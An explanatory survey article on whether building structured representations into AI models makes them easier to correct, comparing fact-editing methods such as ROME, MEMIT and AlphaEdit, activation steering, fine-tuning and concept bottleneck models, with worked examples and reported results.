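# Does building structured representations into AI models make their behavior easier to correct?

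## What is built-in structure, and what counts as correcting a model?

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on many examples and adjusting them a little each time, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody decides what any single weight should stand for, so when the finished network makes a mistake, there is no obvious place to fix it, as there would be if a programmer could correct a line of code.

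Some researchers build models in which certain parts have an assigned job, such as a number that is supposed to represent only "bone spur", or a table of facts stored outside the network. *Built-in structure* means parts like these, which the designer assigned to concepts, objects, rules, facts or capabilities before or during training. A *dense model* is a neural network without such assignments, where each concept or fact is spread across many shared weights. Ordinary large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are dense.

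A *correction* is a deliberate change meant to fix one identified fault without affecting other behavior. An *intervention* is a correction made while the model runs, in which a person or program overwrites an internal value but leaves the weights unchanged. An *edit* is a correction that lasts because it changes a weight, a rule or a stored fact.

### Why one weight serves many purposes

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) described a network's weights as "its only form of memory" in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. A dense model therefore stores everything it has learned in the same weights. In a language model, that includes both facts and command of the language. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that storing the two together makes it extremely hard to update one without disturbing the other.

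A single neuron, one of the units whose values the weights combine, can respond to several kinds of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five made-up features in two dimensions. When the features all occurred often, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

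Overlap causes little trouble here because rare features seldom occur together. Larger spaces also allow more of it, since a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Overlap does cause interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbors. It also complicates correcting the model, because a change along one direction also affects any features that overlap it. How much of this holds outside toy networks is an open question, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

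### Five kinds of built-in structure

One kind of built-in structure is a layer of named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes a model that first predicts ten clinical findings from a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then grades the arthritis from those findings alone. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur, they can overwrite that value, and the model recomputes the grade.

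An object slot is one of a fixed number of vectors (lists of numbers) that compete to represent the separate objects in a scene. In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), all slots have the same format, and any slot can hold any object.

Built-in structure can take the form of rules or programs. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a common hybrid in which a neural network turns raw data into symbols and a symbolic system reasons over them. The symbolic system's rules are written out, so a person can read and rewrite them.

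Zhao and colleagues trained language models to look facts up in an external database of 54.6 million entries, each of which maps an entity and a relation to a value. They left the looked-up values out of the training objective so that training would do little to store them in the weights. Someone can then change a fact by editing its entry in the database.

A designer can reserve a group of weights for a given capability by arranging training so that only those weights learn it. Deleting them should then delete the capability.

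### Four kinds of fault

The smallest fault is one wrong answer. For example, the x-ray model grades one knee as severe because of an artifact, and the goal is to correct only that grade.

Correcting a wrong fact also means correcting the answers that depend on it. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives the example of editing a model to reflect that Keir Starmer has replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister. The edited model should then also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is, even though the edit contained nothing about a spouse.

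A wrong rule, or a shortcut, produces errors across a whole class of inputs. Greff and colleagues point to image classifiers that rely more on texture than on shape. Relabeling one photograph does not fix that. An unwanted capability is a problem even if its outputs are accurate, because the model should not be able to produce them at all, as with private data or harmful instructions. Pohl and colleagues count the removal of such material, known as unlearning, as a form of model editing.

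How far a fix should spread depends on the fault. The fix for the misread knee need not affect any other case, but a fix meant to remove a capability has to hold for every phrasing of a prompt, because the capability is still there if even one phrasing elicits it.

### Measuring a correction

*Success* is how often a correction replaces the targeted fault with the right behavior, rather than just different behavior. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tested *steering*, which pushes a model's internal state along a chosen direction while it runs. They used 87 cases in which the language model Qwen3-8B tried to call a software tool when it should have declined to answer. Steering moved the model off the wrong choice in 59.8% of cases but onto the right one in only 43.7%, so in about 16% it replaced one error with another.

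*Transfer* is how far a correction also fixes the same fault in new wordings, scenes or tasks. *Specificity* is how far it leaves right answers and unrelated behavior unchanged, and the demanding place to test it is close to the fault. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) therefore tests each edit on nearby subjects for which the old answer is still true. (People who edit facts in language models call success, transfer and specificity reliability, generalizability and locality.)

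*Durability* is whether a correction survives later edits and further training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that, after fine-tuning, models retain edited facts less well than facts from their original training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that how much of an edit is lost depends on the editing method.

*Net gain* is the number of errors fixed minus the number of right answers broken. One of Li and Li's interventions fixed 92 decisions and broke 13, for a net gain of 79. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), nudging a model to write another step before answering school math problems fixed 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that a detector had flagged but broke 14 right ones, for a net gain of only 12.

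Net gain is a convenient figure, but it hides how many right answers an intervention breaks. On the small model Phi-3.5-mini, Li and Li measured a net gain of 55 for an intervention that broke 52 of the 93 right answers it touched. People who had been relying on those 93 answers would probably not consider it a repair.

The choice of test can move an editing method from first place to last. Pohl and colleagues compared four editing methods on the language model GPT-J. MEMIT, which rewrites weights in chosen layers, came first with a score of 0.866 on a test of which of two given answers the model rated more likely. It came last with 0.312 on a test of whether the model's top choice for each token matched the new answer.

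### A worked example

Suppose a machine sorts potatoes. It should reject green and rotten potatoes and pass the rest, including muddy ones, since mud washes off. But it also rejects muddy ones. The machine gives each potato a score and rejects any that scores above 0.5.

In the dense version, a potato reaches the scoring stage as just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and

score = 3h₁ + 1h₂.

A green potato produces (1, 0), a rotten one (0, 1), a muddy one (1, 1) and a clean, sound one (0, 0). Mud has no number of its own. The scores are 3, 1, 4 and 0, so the muddy potato lands in the reject bin. An engineer makes the smallest change to the two weights that brings the muddy score down to 0, which is to subtract 2 from each:

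score = 1h₁ − 1h₂.

The muddy potato now passes, but so does the rotten one, which scores −1. The green one scores 1 and is still rejected. Mud also looks different in different conditions. Mud under a lamp produces (1.5, 0.5), which still scores 1 and fails, while wet mud produces (0.5, 1.5), which scores −1 and passes.

No choice of weights would fix this model. The first weight must exceed 0.5 to reject green potatoes, and the second must exceed 0.5 to reject rotten ones. A muddy potato's score is the sum of the two weights, so it exceeds 1.

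The other version has one variable each for green, rot and mud, which reads 1 when the thing is present and 0 when it is absent:

score = 3·green + 1·rot + 4·mud.

It makes the same mistake. The engineer sets the weight on mud to 0, and then every muddy potato passes in any light and no other score changes. The fix transfers to other conditions because the example assumes that the mud detector works in all of them. If the detector had mistaken wet mud for rot, the wet potatoes would still be rejected.

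Now let the mud variable carry something extra. Rot and mud both look like dark patches, so suppose that after training the mud variable reads 0.2 for a rotten potato, and that the scoring stage has come to depend on it:

score = 3·green + 0.2·rot + 4·mud.

A rotten potato scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and the machine rejects it, so the machine appears to work correctly. But when the engineer sets the weight on mud to 0, the rotten potato scores 0.2 and passes. An intervention can cause the same error. If an inspector sees no mud on a rotten potato and correctly changes its mud value from 0.2 to 0, the machine passes a potato it would otherwise have rejected.

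The table shows how all three edits scored on the same 130 potatoes. Ten are muddy and in daylight, as when the engineer found the fault. Another 20 are muddy, 10 of them under a lamp and 10 wet. The machine had judged the remaining 100 correctly, and of these 30 are green, 20 rotten and 50 sound.

| Model | Success | Transfer | Specificity | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, two shared weights | 10 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
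| One variable per concept | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 | 30 − 0 = 30 |
| One variable per concept, mud variable also carries rot | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 30 − 20 = 10 |

*Leakage* is information that reaches the output through a structured part but isn't what that part's label describes. Trained concept bottlenecks also leak, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that leakage undermines interventions. A *bypass* is a route from input to output that avoids the structured part. If the potato machine had a second line from the camera to the score, and that line added 1 for mud, no change to the mud variable would get a muddy potato through. Koh and colleagues rule out bypasses in their design for this reason.

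The example puts the dense model at a disadvantage by making it fit three concepts into two numbers. Real networks have thousands of dimensions, and their nonlinear steps can filter out some of the interference.

### Two opposing expectations

The hope that separate parts can be fixed separately goes back to an old argument about minds. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They explained this by proposing that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, and that a part contributes roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. They contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a person can learn any entry without knowing the rest.

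Correcting one entry in a phrase book leaves the others unchanged, so the fix is perfectly specific but doesn't transfer, and a mistranslated word stays wrong on every other page. In a system built from shared parts, correcting the word once changes every sentence that uses it. This works only to the extent that the part means the same thing everywhere, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves grant that idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are exceptions.

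Good behavior alone does not show which kind of system one has. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language of only four sentences, which a network could store as a list. The list would perform perfectly, but correcting one entry would leave the other three unchanged. They hold that neural networks have yet to meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favorable to networks, arguing that the gap between them and humans remains but is "smaller than ever before".

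Greff and colleagues trace the difficulty to what they call binding. Suppose a network represents a scene by switching on "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". That pattern fits both a red apple beside a green pear and a green apple beside a red pear. If the network gets the pear's color wrong, the error can't be corrected in the representation because no part of it holds the color of the pear alone. They propose that the network learn a separate, reusable representation for each object, rather than adding a symbolic system to it.

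*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues on practical grounds for constraining a model's form so that people can follow it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, especially for structured data with meaningful features. Interpretability is harder to achieve with photographs and free text, though Rudin expects some forms of it to be possible in computer vision.

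Sutton (2019) argues against building in such structure in *The Bitter Lesson*. He describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in their own knowledge of the domain, which helps at first and then plateaus, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes them. In chess that method was massive search, which beat Kasparov in 1997, and in Go it was search combined with learning from self-play. Sutton says designers should not build in concepts such as objects, space and symmetries, because the world is endlessly complex and a model should discover that complexity for itself. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) contrasts this position with that of Goyal and Bengio, who hold that reliable generalization to unfamiliar cases needs built-in biases that scale alone does not supply.

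Sutton's essay is about performance, but it also matters for correction. If its lesson holds, a model with built-in structure will tend to be weaker than a general one, so few people will want it even if it is easy to fix. A stronger general model may also not have the fault in the first place. Neither point settles which model is easier to fix once a fault appears. Sutton describes how knowledge-based chess programs lost but doesn't discuss how hard they were to debug.

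## How well can dense models be corrected after training?

People can already try to correct a fault in a dense model by rewriting some of its weights, steering it while it runs, fine-tuning it on examples of the right behavior, or changing the instructions it receives. Built-in structure is worth adding only if it works better than these methods.

### Rewriting a fact

The standard way to change a single fact is *locate-then-edit*, which means finding the place in the network that supplies the fact and then computing a change to the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced the best-known early version, ROME (rank-one model editing). Someone could use ROME, for example, to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

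To find where to make a correction, the editor runs the model three times on the words "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run records every internal state. The second adds random noise to the name "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". The third repeats the noise but restores one recorded state, at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word). If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carries the fact. Over 1,000 statements on GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect came from the middle layers' MLPs, which process each token separately. Attention, which moves information between tokens, mattered less there.

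ROME then treats a weight matrix *W* inside the MLP as a lookup table. The input vector *k*, called the key, identifies the subject, and the output *Wk*, called the value, carries what the model recalls about it. To get the key, ROME averages the vectors that reach *W* at the end of "Space Needle" when the name follows each of 50 short random lead-ins. Next, an optimizer searches for a value that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

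What remains is a least-squares problem. Put the keys and target values of the new facts into matrices K₁ and V₁, and those of the facts to keep into K₀ and V₀. The editor wants the weight change Δ that minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the penalty for disturbing the others. The solution is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

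ROME solves a similar problem for one fact at a time and requires the new fact to fit exactly. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so in practice K₀ comes from about 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia.

The formula also shows where side effects come from. For a single new fact with key *k* and error r = v − Wk, the change to some other fact with key k′ is

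Δk′ = r × [kᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹k′].

The bracket is a single number that measures how much the two keys overlap. Unless it is zero, the edit also pushes the other fact in the direction from Seattle to Paris. The potato machine had the same problem, but it is less severe here because there are thousands of dimensions.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the overlap between an edit and the facts the model should keep. It multiplies the weight change Δ by a matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the edited layer's inputs for a sample of those facts. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, where W is the layer's original weights, so the layer's outputs for the sampled facts stay the same however large the edit is. In real data, these inputs are exactly zero in few directions, so the method also treats near-zero directions as zero, and the outputs are preserved only approximately.

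After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, models edited with AlphaEdit assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But AlphaEdit's edits also reduced specificity, measured on closely related subjects, from 89.5% to 67.9%. The proof that AlphaEdit protects other facts holds only approximately, and it doesn't cover neighboring facts outside the sample used to compute the edits.

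The "locate" half of the method is also less reliable than it looks. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) notes that the layers identified by causal tracing, the three-run search above, do not always give the best edits. It cites *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) for this finding, and it chose its own layers by testing them.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

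A high success rate in model editing may mean only that the model now produces a certain word after a certain name. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), using nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100.

Liu and colleagues edited a model to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then had it complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After the edit, "English" is the one answer that must be wrong. In a second test, they edited the model with the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English, then asked what it is. In a third, they gave the model the new fact as a statement and asked whether it was true or false.

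The table gives the results for MEMIT, in percent. The first three columns of figures show how often the model gave exactly the edit's target answer. That answer is right in the first column and wrong in the next two. The last column shows how often the model called the new fact true.

| Model and dataset | Plain edit, plain question | Plain edit, negated question | Negated edit, plain question | True-or-false |
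|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| Llama, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen, Multi-CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 37.3 |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 39.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 14.9 |

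The other eight methods did about as badly. Across all nine, the edited Llama models gave the new answer to 67–77% of negated questions from Multi-CounterFact and 83–89% of those from ZsRE. AlphaEdit's extra protection made no real difference (73.1% and 87.5%).

Liu and colleagues' figures don't fully support their claim that every method collapses on every dataset. On Wiki-CounterFact, the Llama models gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated questions. There are also exceptions in the true-or-false scores, such as EMMET's 74.1% on MQuAKE with Qwen, although EMMET had answered only 38.2% of the plain questions correctly.

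Their explanation is that the editing objective specifies when to output "English" but never when not to. Word order makes this worse. A language model processes text from left to right, so its state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. An edit attached to that state acts in both cases, and only later layers can account for the "not".

The experiment has limitations. The tables don't include results for the unedited models, so some of the failure on negated questions may reflect the models' ordinary weakness with "not". Every model had received 2,000 edits, and a model with a single edit might do better. The true-or-false scoring also excludes cases where the model answered "true" both before and after the edit but keeps those where it switched from "true" to "false", which lowers the scores. These limitations don't explain how a model can produce a new fact 97%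 of the time but call it true 33% of the time.

### Facts that depend on the edited one

An edit that names a new British prime minister should also change a model's answer about the prime minister's spouse, but not its answer about the capital. RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2024, tests both requirements. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that, on average, models edited with typical methods updated 62.5% of the benchmark's facts that should have changed, but also lost 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same.

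Even the 62.5% may be an overestimate. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the benchmark's test answers appear word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by copying.

How well a model handles the consequences of an edit depends heavily on the kind of consequence. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 single edits involving well-known entities. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the subject, such as "Britain" for "the United Kingdom". It correctly answered 48% of questions about the new answer, such as who that person's spouse is, and 21% of questions about logical consequences, as when a new fact about someone's brother implies a fact about the brother's siblings. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and SUIT's own method all scored zero on questions that identify the subject through another fact, such as who leads the country where Big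 Ben stands.

These zeros suggest that the detours are harder than logical consequences, which *ChainEdit* (2025) calls the hardest kind. This is probably because the edit is attached to the key for "the United Kingdom", and a question that describes the country without naming it may never produce that key in the edited layer.

### Thousands of edits

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* used a method called MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into the model GPT-J at once. The edited model got 96.7% of them right, and 89.7% when the questions were reworded. But corrections normally arrive over months, as people find faults. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to make edits to GPT-J one at a time, and after about 1,400 edits the model abruptly began to lose what it had learned.

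AlphaEdit remains effective through more edits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced its original success rates at 2,000 edits, then tested it with more. By 5,000 edits, success on all four models had dropped from at least 97% to between 48% and 49%. An edit counts as successful if the model rates the new answer above the old one, so these rates are no better than chance. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real.

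Editing facts in Llama 3 8B seriously damaged its other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. After about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

The same study also found problems that matter even for short runs of edits. AlphaEdit worked poorly on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, with success rates of 48.9% and 45.3% at inserting deliberately false facts, probably because those models arrange their layers differently. The original models often wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, even though the success rate was 99%. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

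Newer methods raise the limit. In *HiEdit* (2026), Llama 3 8B kept roughly its original scores on most of the language tasks after 10,000 edits and still did well after 20,000. Those tasks measure general ability, so they don't show whether the edits pass a negation test. *EtCon* (2025) scored edits under conditions closer to real use. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ZsRE, the strongest competing method averaged 12.5 out of 100 across success, transfer and specificity. EtCon's two-stage method, which makes localized updates and then trains the model further to consolidate them, averaged 51.5. However, its specificity was only between 24% and 34% across the models and datasets tested.

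*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports less favorable results for AlphaEdit than Suresh and Hariharan do. In its tests, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. This suggests a crude remedy, which is to keep a list of every correction and apply the whole list to the original weights at once whenever a new one comes in. The reliable record of the corrections would then be the list, outside the model.

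### Steering

Many faults are tendencies rather than facts, such as flattering the user or refusing too often. Steering aims at these. In a common version, contrastive activation addition, a researcher collects pairs of answers that do and do not show the behavior. The difference between the model's average internal states for the two groups gives a direction *v*. While the model runs, a program replaces its state *x* with

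x′ = x + αv,

where α sets the strength and its sign decides whether the model shows more or less of the behavior.

Strong enough steering will change almost anything about a model, including abilities the user wants to keep. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured how far models can be steered before those abilities suffer. Raj steered seven behaviors up and down in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the strongest useful setting that kept losses on three general tests within a fixed limit, then checked it on new questions.

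With a loss limit of one percentage point, the best choice in 32 of the 56 combinations was not to steer. Of the other 24 settings, only 9 both changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on the fresh questions. With a limit of three points, 40 settings worked, and with five points, 43 did. Raj points out that the one-point result partly reflects statistical caution, since small samples make it hard to rule out a small loss.

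Steering had a modest effect where it worked. Across all the chosen settings, it raised the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points on average, while random pushes of the same size did almost nothing.

The budget limited losses only on the tests it covered. Under the three-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by an average of 10 points. Each model was tested on 64 questions, so most of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

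Raj chose the settings using two-option questions, and they carried over unevenly to free writing. Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering toward refusal produced slightly less refusal than no steering. For hallucination, steering in *either* direction worsened the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. A language model did this grading with no human check, but the hallucination result is still worrying for anyone steering a model to make it more truthful.

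### Where dense editing works best

Edits work much better when the model already behaves correctly on some other input. The editor can then copy an internal state that is known to work, whereas adding a new fact requires using an optimizer to create one.

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of image classifiers that rely on shortcuts. In one test, they trained a classifier with a backdoor, so that a small pattern in any image triggered a wrong label. They then took one image with the pattern and a clean copy, and edited the weights so that the patterned image produced the same internal values as the clean one. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.3%, while overall accuracy barely changed (93.67% to 93.65%). Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images left the backdoor working 13.2% of the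 time. In a separate test, an edit made from one image with the pattern in the bottom right corner also cut the backdoor's success rate from over 99% to about 9% when the pattern was elsewhere.

They also corrected a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to associate colored patches in the photographs with benign lesions. Its accuracy was 26 points higher on images with patches than on images without. They cleaned ten images by hand, covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Correcting the model with these images reduced the gap to 1.5 points and slightly raised overall accuracy. So a handful of examples can remove a shortcut from a dense model, provided that someone has noticed the shortcut and can make clean copies of the images.

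The most impressive result so far is in *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026), which tested in simulation π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the robot usually picked up the cube but dropped it before reaching the bowl. Abbas and Seraj replayed 21 of these mistakes with different wordings. Renaming the cube changed nothing, but moving "in the bowl" next to "cube" prevented nearly all of the mistakes, so the robot had the skill and was misreading the instruction.

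They then edited the weights to reproduce the effect of the clearer wording. Using six of the recorded mistakes, they took the average inputs to each edited layer under the original instruction as keys. The values were the changes the clearer instruction made to the model's internal state. They calculated the weight change with the same kind of least-squares formula that MEMIT uses, without any training.

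On 128 new starting positions, with the original instruction, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106. It fixed 81 runs and broke 2. Rerunning this robot with unchanged weights flips about a third of outcomes, but in both directions, and a random edit of the same size did not help.

The fix also transferred to two other tasks. The robot picked up a pair of eyeglasses in 44 of 64 attempts, up from 22, and put the cube to the left of the bowl in 36, up from 8. It never put the cube to the right in 32 attempts, before or after the fix. Abbas and Seraj found no clear harm on the remaining tasks, but they ran most of those only 16 or 32 times, and even 32 paired runs can reliably detect only changes of about 27 percentage points or more.

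Edits to other faults failed. Ten attempted edits did not get the robot to pick up a flat box that it had never managed to lift. Seven AI agents each tried to fix a different task, and only the one working on the misread instruction produced an edit that passed. Abbas and Seraj conclude that editing is appropriate when some input makes the network do the right thing, and that training is needed when none does.

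### Fine-tuning and written instructions

Fine-tuning can teach a model what it lacks, but it is imprecise with individual facts. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 2,000 new facts reached 83.3% success, but specificity fell from 89.5% to 46.6%. Fine-tuning is better suited to broad changes in behavior. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model score business proposals the way each of nine experts did. AlphaEdit did better than a light form of fine-tuning for five experts, by at most 5 points, and fine-tuning did better for the other four, once by almost 26 points. Putting a few of the expert's past scores in the prompt gave the best result for one expert and tied for best for another. They measured agreement with the experts but did not check what else the training or editing had changed.

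A written instruction is the easiest correction to make, and it leaves the weights unchanged. With the clearer wording and no edit, the robot succeeded in 57 of 64 runs, while the edited model succeeded in 50 from the same starting positions. That difference is small enough to be chance. The edit is therefore useful mainly when nobody can change the robot's instructions.

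## Does overriding a named concept fix the answer?

To edit a dense model, a person first has to find the part to change. A concept bottleneck model has that part already labeled, as a layer of numbers with names such as "black wings", and a person can overwrite a number when it is wrong. Whether this improves the answer depends on how the designers trained the model and on what other information the numbers encode.

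### Three ways to train the same model

Koh and colleagues split the model into two parts. The first, *g*, turns a photograph *x* into a list of concept values. The second, *f*, turns that list into a label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). They train the model on photographs that people have annotated with the concepts and the right label, to reduce two measures of error. The *concept loss* compares the predicted concepts with the annotated ones, and the *label loss* compares the predicted label with the right one.

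In independent training, *g* learns to predict the annotated concepts from photographs, while *f* learns to predict labels from the annotated concepts. The label predictor *f* therefore never encounters a mistake made by *g*. In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the values *g* actually produces, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing

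label loss + λ × concept loss.

A large λ keeps the concept values close to the annotations. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose "concept" layer can encode anything that helps predict the label.

### The bird test

Koh and colleagues' best-known test uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color and beak shape. Before any corrections, the independent model named the wrong species 24.0% of the time, the sequential model 24.3% and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck models got only about 3% of the attributes wrong on average.

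A program then simulated an expert by replacing the model's attributes with the annotated ones, one group at a time (all the wing-color attributes together, for example), in random order. It skipped any part of the bird that the photograph didn't show. Corrections did not improve the joint model's accuracy. Accuracy rose substantially in the other two models, though only after several groups had been corrected, and it rose most in the independent model. That makes sense, because the independent model's *f* learned from annotated concepts.

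Corrections worked faster on the knee x-rays. Replacing two of the ten predicted clinical findings with the true ones cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with a low λ, replacing all the findings with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate.

The bird results are probably too optimistic. The annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. When the program corrected an attribute, it was giving the model information about the species, which is what the model has to predict. A birdwatcher making the corrections would see only the bird in the photograph and would sometimes get an attribute wrong.

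### One override in two models

Suppose a model distinguishes song thrushes, which are brown, from male blackbirds. It has one concept, "black wings", with a value *w* between 0 and 1. The thrush score is always 0, the blackbird score is 10*w* − 5, and the higher score wins. Glare makes one blackbird's wings look pale, so the model sets *w* to 0.45. The blackbird scores −0.5, and the model answers "thrush". A birdwatcher changes *w* to 1, which raises the blackbird score to 5 and fixes the answer.

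Now the model must also recognize alpine choughs, which are black too but have red legs. Leg color is not on the list of concepts. Joint training can still separate the two black birds by giving them different values of *w*, say 0.7 for a typical blackbird and 0.95 for a typical chough. Both count as "yes", so the concept still looks perfectly accurate. The blackbird score is now 10w − 4 and the chough score is 20w − 12.5.

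| Photograph | *w* | Thrush | Blackbird | Chough | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical thrush | 0.1 | 0 | −3 | −10.5 | Thrush |
| Typical blackbird | 0.7 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | Blackbird |
| Typical chough | 0.95 | 0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Chough |
| Blackbird in glare | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 | −3.5 | Blackbird |
| Same blackbird after the override | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7.5 | Chough |

The birdwatcher makes the same true correction as before, but now it turns a right answer into a wrong one, because the override erases information about the legs that had leaked into the wing value. However, a strict model that gave both black birds the same *w* could not distinguish them.

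Choosing a value less extreme than 1 doesn't necessarily help. In the joint bird model, the concept layer passes on raw scores with no upper limit, so no fixed number means "yes", and Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values instead. If choughs were common in the example, that percentile would be about 0.95, and the model would still answer "chough".

### Leakage that accuracy doesn't reveal

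Two models with the same accuracy can respond differently to correction. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on synthetic images of 3D shapes, changing only λ, which was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. Both predicted concepts and labels with 100.0% accuracy. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a label predictor trained on the true concepts, while the model with λ = 0.01 did 67 percentage points worse than that predictor.

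Their score for this kind of leakage uses mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If ĉ is the predicted concept value, c the annotated one and y the label, the leakage is

[I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y),

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label and negative results count as zero. In the bird example, the true answer to "black wings?" only separates thrushes from the other two species. The predicted value separates all three, so the score is above zero. A second score measures how much the predicted concepts reveal about one another beyond what the true ones do.

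Across eight datasets, the correlation between the first score and the shortfall after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older measure was also clearly positive for independently trained models that pass on only yes-or-no values and so cannot leak. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduces leakage but never removes it, and a very high λ can make training fail.

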